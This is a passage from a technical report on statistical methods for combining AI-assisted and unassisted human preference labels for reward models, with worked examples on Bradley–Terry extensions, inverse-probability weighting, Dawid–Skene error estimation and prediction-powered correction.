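or 955 hours. Giving quotations on every factual item and none on the rest, with no way to measure their effect, would take 56,000 minutes. The comparisons therefore add only about 2% to the raters' time, although the developer also has to pay the specialists and accept 1,000 factual labels that never had the benefit of a quotation.

Suppose raters change their choice on 14% of the factual pairs after seeing quotations, and on 4% of pairs after a plain second look. The quotations then account for roughly ten points of the change, and the specialists' checks show whether raters are moving toward the more accurate answers. If raters also change their choice on 10% of the taste pairs, the quotations are influencing judgments they weren't meant to affect, and the developer should keep those items unassisted. A figure near 4% would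 suggest that the quotations do little harm on taste pairs, but also that there is little reason to provide them.

The developer should run all three groups throughout the project, not just at the start. Practice can remove the benefit of quotations, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters, so a developer who tests only in the first week could keep providing assistance for months after it stops improving the labels.

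## Statistics for combining assisted and unassisted labels

A developer who has recorded which labels involved AI still has to decide how to analyze the assisted and unassisted labels together. The simplest approach is to ignore the record and pool all the labels. In the earlier invented example, 27 of 100 unassisted raters picked the safe answer about paracetamol, compared with 73 of 100 who had seen the leaflet. The 200 pooled labels split evenly, so fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0. The reward model would score the two answers equally, although each group clearly preferred a different one.

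The pooled result also depends on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. If four in five labels were assisted, about 64% would favor the safe answer and the gap would be about 0.6, even though nobody had changed their mind. Statisticians call such data a mixture. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of several Bradley–Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze". If the developer records which labels were assisted, they don't have to infer the groups from the choices alone.

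### Why hard items distort the comparison

As the chatbot example showed, useful assistance can look harmful when raters ask for it mainly on hard items. This selective use also distorts a model's win rate (the share of comparisons it wins), even on questions with no correct answer.

In a hypothetical case, raters compare a new model with an old one on 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. They prefer the new model on 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, whether or not they have help. They ask for help on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones.

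| Kind of label | Easy questions | Hard questions | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 200 | 800 | 56% |
| Unassisted | 800 | 200 | 74% |

Assistance seems to lower the new model's win rate by 18 points, although it has no effect. The standard remedy is to weight each label by one divided by the probability that its question would get that kind of label, assisted or unassisted. An assisted label on an easy question has a weight of 5 (1/0.2), and one on a hard question has a weight of 1.25 (1/0.8). With these weights, the assisted and unassisted win rates are both 65%, the correct figure.

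The remedy requires the developer to know those chances. If raters choose when to use AI, the developer can only estimate the chances from recorded features such as the topic, which may not capture what made a question hard for a particular rater. Under random assignment, the developer sets the chances. In the plan for 10,000 comparisons, a factual question had a one in three chance of getting an unassisted first answer, while every question of taste got one. To estimate unassisted preference over the whole dataset, the developer should therefore count each unassisted factual label three times.

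Weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of being observed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which compares ways of combining human and AI annotations, notes that one method of correcting AI errors requires the chance of a human annotation to be known and above zero. Under the plan, raters never saw quotations from the start on questions of taste, so the data can't show how they would judge those questions if they did.

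### Adding assistance to the Bradley–Terry model

To represent both kinds of label at once, the developer can add an assistance indicator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = d + h × [(r − 1) × d + s]

The terms are:

- d, the gap between the scores of A and B when raters have no help
- h, the indicator, which is 1 for an assisted label and 0 for an unassisted one
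- r, which measures how strongly assisted raters respond to the gap, so that a value above 1 makes their choices more consistent and a value between 0 and 1 makes them noisier
- s, the shift that assistance adds toward A (if positive) or toward B (if negative)

For an unassisted label, z is d, so the basic formula applies. For an assisted label, z is r × d + s. If the gap d is 1, r is 1 and s is 0.5, then z rises from 1 to 1.5 and the probability of choosing A from 73% to 82%.

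A change in noise could produce the same increase. If r is 1.5 and there is no shift, z is also 1.5. To tell a change in noise from a shift, the developer needs pairs with different gaps.

| Gap without help | Unassisted | Less noise (r = 1.5, s = 0) | Shift toward A (r = 1, s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 38% |

Less noise strengthens whichever preference raters already had and has no effect when they were evenly divided. A shift moves every pair in the same direction and can reverse a preference. For the paracetamol pair, where the gap went from −1 to 1, a shift of 2 fits the data, but no positive value of r fits without a shift.

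The developer would need a great many labels to estimate a separate shift for every pair. Sports statisticians handle a similar problem with home advantage by giving every home team the same bonus. Fang and colleagues treat this as a special case of Bradley–Terry models that include known features of each comparison. In a rating tool that suggests verdicts, the suggested answer can take the place of the home team. The developer sets s to +b when the tool suggests A and −b when it suggests B, then estimates the single number b from the whole dataset. If r is fixed at 1, standard logistic regression software can do this. For a tool that shows only quotations, the model needs a different feature, such as which answer the quotation contradicts.

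Most existing models of unreliable raters include noise but no such shift. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each AI judge a number like r. Crowd-BT, an older method for crowdworkers that *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) uses as a baseline, gives each worker a reliability between 0 and 1, which works like the chance of reporting the true preference rather than its opposite. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. A rater who flips a coin on 20% of items would pick A 68% of the time instead of 73%, or 32% instead of 27%. Such carelessness pulls every preference toward 50%, so it can't represent the vaccine experiment, in which Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions moved people's tags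 toward the AI's choices.

Random assignment gives assisted and unassisted items similar gaps, so the developer can estimate the average values of r and b. To detect changes that cancel out in the average, the developer also needs double-labeled items.

Even the extended model can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because Bradley–Terry scores always put answers in a consistent order. Where the formula doesn't fit, the pairs that raters judge most often have the most influence on the scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that two ways of choosing pairs can then give different rankings of the same language models, even with unlimited data. The paper uses the same kind of weights as in the win-rate example to prevent this.

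### Which judgment the reward model should predict

A developer can also give the indicator to a reward model as an input, so that the reward model learns two scores for each answer. The developer must then set the indicator to 0 or 1 when using the reward model to train the main model. If it is 0, the reward model predicts what raters would choose unassisted, and in the paracetamol example it would reward the answer with the dangerous dose. If it is 1, the reward model predicts assisted judgment and rewards the safe answer, but its scores also reflect any influence the assistant had on raters in matters of taste.

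The third option is to set the indicator to assisted for factual questions and unassisted for questions of taste. This makes sense if tests have shown that the assistance improves factual accuracy. The reward model must score all answers to one question under the same setting, or a difference between settings could look like a difference in quality. For questions that involve both facts and taste, like the paracetamol one, a developer could collect separate labels for accuracy and style and use a different setting for each.

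Switching settings can have a side effect, because training responds to the size of a score gap as well as its direction. Under the standard theory, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* sets out, the best possible result of training satisfies

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. If assistance only makes raters more consistent, it will still make the main model change more on factual questions than on questions of taste. That may be what the developer wants, but it should be a deliberate choice.

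### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

Another family of methods estimates each rater's error rates when the right answers are unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the original version for medical records, where observers can make mistakes and a patient's true response is unavailable. The calculation can start by treating the majority answer on each item as probably correct. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, updates the answers by giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

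Preference labels require changes to this method. On a question of taste, it would treat a minority preference as a mistake, so the developer should use it only for factual judgments, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. The developer should also estimate separate error rates for each rater's assisted and unassisted work, since a careful rater may become less accurate when a tool suggests a verdict.

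The last and hardest change is to account for dependence between raters. The original method assumes that raters make errors independently, but raters who see the same AI output don't. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this problem in AI judges. It gives an example with three judges where assuming independence almost certainly leads to the wrong answer, even though the calculation uses each judge's correct error rates. Its solution adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together.

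With assisted raters, the developer knows more about the source of the shared errors, because the tool has logged what the AI said. It can estimate how raters behave when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts on the hard sentences were right 86% of the time when the AI was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences. If three such raters give the same answer, the chance that they are right depends on whether they agree with the AI:

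| Three raters' shared answer | Ignoring the AI's verdict | Taking the verdict into account |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 93% | 85% |
| Opposite to the AI's | 93% | 96% |

For example, when the three agree with the AI, the chance that they are right is

(0.605 × 0.86³) / (0.605 × 0.86³ + 0.395 × 0.55³) = 85%

The first column uses the raters' average accuracy of 69.8% and treats both answers as equally likely beforehand. The second assumes that the raters' errors are independent once we know whether the AI was right, which is doubtful because some sentences confuse everybody. Still, three people who overrule the AI should provide stronger evidence than three who go along with it, and the unmodified method treats both cases the same.

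This calculation used reference labels to determine when the AI was right. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without either reference labels or the independence assumption, an analyst cannot use Dawid and Skene's approach to get exact error rates and can establish only a range. A developer who wants to apply the method to assisted labels should therefore pay specialists to check some of the items.

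### Correcting many assisted labels with a few unassisted ones

If a developer wants to know what people prefer without help but has mostly assisted labels, it can measure the effect of assistance on a small sample and subtract it from the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method of this kind, which extends an older technique from survey sampling. They combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements:

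estimate = average prediction in the large set − average of (prediction − measurement) in the small set

The second term is the average error of the predictions. To adapt the method, the developer uses assisted labels as the predictions and unassisted labels as the measurements.

In an invented example, a model wins 62% of 10,000 assisted comparisons. The developer also draws a separate random sample of 500 items from the same pool and has each one judged both with and without assistance. On these, the model wins 60% of the assisted comparisons and 54% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore adds six points, and the estimate of unassisted preference is

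62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%

The developer could instead ignore the assisted labels and report 54% from the 500 unassisted ones. Both approaches are unbiased, but they differ in their standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the corrected estimate, it is

√(variance of the change / 500 + variance of the assisted labels / 10,000)

Suppose assistance changes 9% of the double-labeled items in the model's favor and 3% against it. Counting these as +1 and −1 and the rest as 0, the average change is 0.06 and its variance is 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.1164. The variance of the assisted labels is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore about 1.6 points, compared with √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500), or 2.2 points, for the unassisted labels alone. Without the assisted labels, the developer would need about 970 unassisted labels instead of 500 to reach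 1.6 points. The smaller error can affect the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 53% to 59% and excludes a tie, while the interval from the unassisted labels alone runs from about 50% to 58% and just includes a tie.

The correction saves labels only when assistance changes few choices. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the basic method can be less precise than using the trusted measurements alone. In this example, the advantage would disappear if assistance shifted choices toward the model on 15% of items and away from it on 9%, although the average effect would still be six points.

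A refinement called power tuning guards against this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 55.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, combined power tuning with a better way of choosing which items humans label. They asked GPT-4o to label texts and state its confidence, then collected more human labels where it was likely to be wrong and weighted them to correct for the uneven sampling.

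They tested the method on existing datasets by estimating five quantities, such as how often news articles lean left. With 500 human labels, its estimates were as precise as those from 30% to 319% more human labels without AI. A version that trusted all the AI labels equally and sampled items for human labeling uniformly did worse than human labels alone on two of the five quantities. Using only AI labels was far worse, and in one case none of the 90% confidence intervals from 100 trials contained the right value. GPT-4o agreed with people most on that task, so high agreement on individual labels didn't guarantee a correct overall result.

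### What the correction assumes about the labels

These methods were built for predictions from a fixed model, but assisted labels come from people, whose behavior depends on when they get help. The assisted labels on the 500 double-labeled items must therefore come from the same kind of assistance as those on the other 10,000. If raters of the 10,000 had help from the start, while raters of the 500 answered first and then got help, the two sets of assisted labels may not match. For instance, the veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less. A correction based on such raters would be too small.

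The developer can avoid this by having one person judge each of the 500 items with help from the start and another judge it without. The difference between the two labels then includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as the effect of assistance. On questions of taste, this disagreement could easily push the share of changed labels past the 24% at which the basic correction stops saving anything. A locked first answer is more precise, but the developer should use it only if the large set uses the same procedure or a test shows that the order makes little difference.

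The 500 items must also be a random sample, or each must have a known chance of selection. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed a subset of items chosen largely because of disagreements over their labels. Choosing items this way helps find mistakes, but a developer who measured the effect of assistance on them and applied it to the whole dataset would probably overcorrect. The developer also should not use the 500 unassisted labels to improve the assistant before measuring its effect, because the assistant could then match unassisted raters unusually well on those items, making the correction too small. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and found that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

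The standard errors above treat every label as independent. If only ten raters judged the 500 items, one rater who trusted AI unusually strongly could affect the labels on 50 of them. The developer should recruit more raters for the double-labeled items and calculate standard errors that account for variation across raters as well as items.

Developers can apply the same idea to rankings and to training. Sargent and colleagues use it to correct Bradley–Terry scores that combine human preferences with predictions from an AI judge. They prove that if the judge is imperfect, reliable estimates require continuing to sample some human comparisons at random. By analogy, their result is another reason to keep collecting unassisted labels throughout a project.

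*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* corrects the training loss instead of a win rate. It calculates the loss on many AI labels, then subtracts the average difference between the losses from AI and human labels on a smaller set that has both. Xia and colleagues found that this worked better than mixing the two kinds of label, which generally leaves the AI's bias in place. Assisted labels could replace the AI labels in the formula, but the experiments didn't test this.

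### How false reports shrink the difference

All these methods depend on knowing which labels are unassisted. Imagine that a model truly wins 64% of assisted comparisons and 54% of unassisted ones, but 20% of the labels marked "unassisted" were in fact assisted. Their apparent win rate is then

80% × 54% + 20% × 64% = 56%

so the true 10-point gap appears as 8. More generally, if every label marked "assisted" is correct, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of "unassisted" labels that are honest.

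A developer who knows that share can divide by it to recover the true gap (8 / 0.8 = 10). But in the earlier calculation of how far to trust a "no", the share of false "no" answers ranged from 0.7% to 22%, depending on how common AI use was. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.9 at the low end of that range and 7.8 at the high end.

The same problem affects the corrected win rate. If 20% of the 500 "unassisted" labels secretly involved the same kind of help, the true effect is 7.5 points rather than the measured six, and unassisted preference is 54.5% rather than 56%. This 1.5-point error is about as large as the standard error, but it doesn't shrink as the developer collects more labels. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, because the crowdworkers who supply the trusted labels may use AI.

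Dividing by the honest share works only if raters hide their AI use on typical items, but they may hide it mainly on hard items, where AI affects their choices most. In the extreme case, assistance changes choices only on the hardest fifth of items, and raters secretly use it on all of those, so the apparent gap is zero however large the true one is. A developer should spend more on preventing outside AI use for the 500 double-labeled items than for the rest, for example by having raters judge them in a supervised session.

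### When unassisted labels are the wrong target

The correction from 62% to 56% treats the effect of assistance as an error. That is right if the developer wants to know what people prefer without help, but not if the labels are meant to show which answer is factually correct. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right more often than unassisted raters, so adjusting its labels toward theirs would have reintroduced their mistakes.

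For factual items, the developer can keep the formula and replace the unassisted labels with reference labels. If specialists checked the 500 items and found that the model had given the more accurate answer on 63% of them, the estimate would be

62% − (60% − 63%) = 65%

The same 10,000 assisted labels would then overestimate unassisted preference by six points and underestimate accuracy by three.
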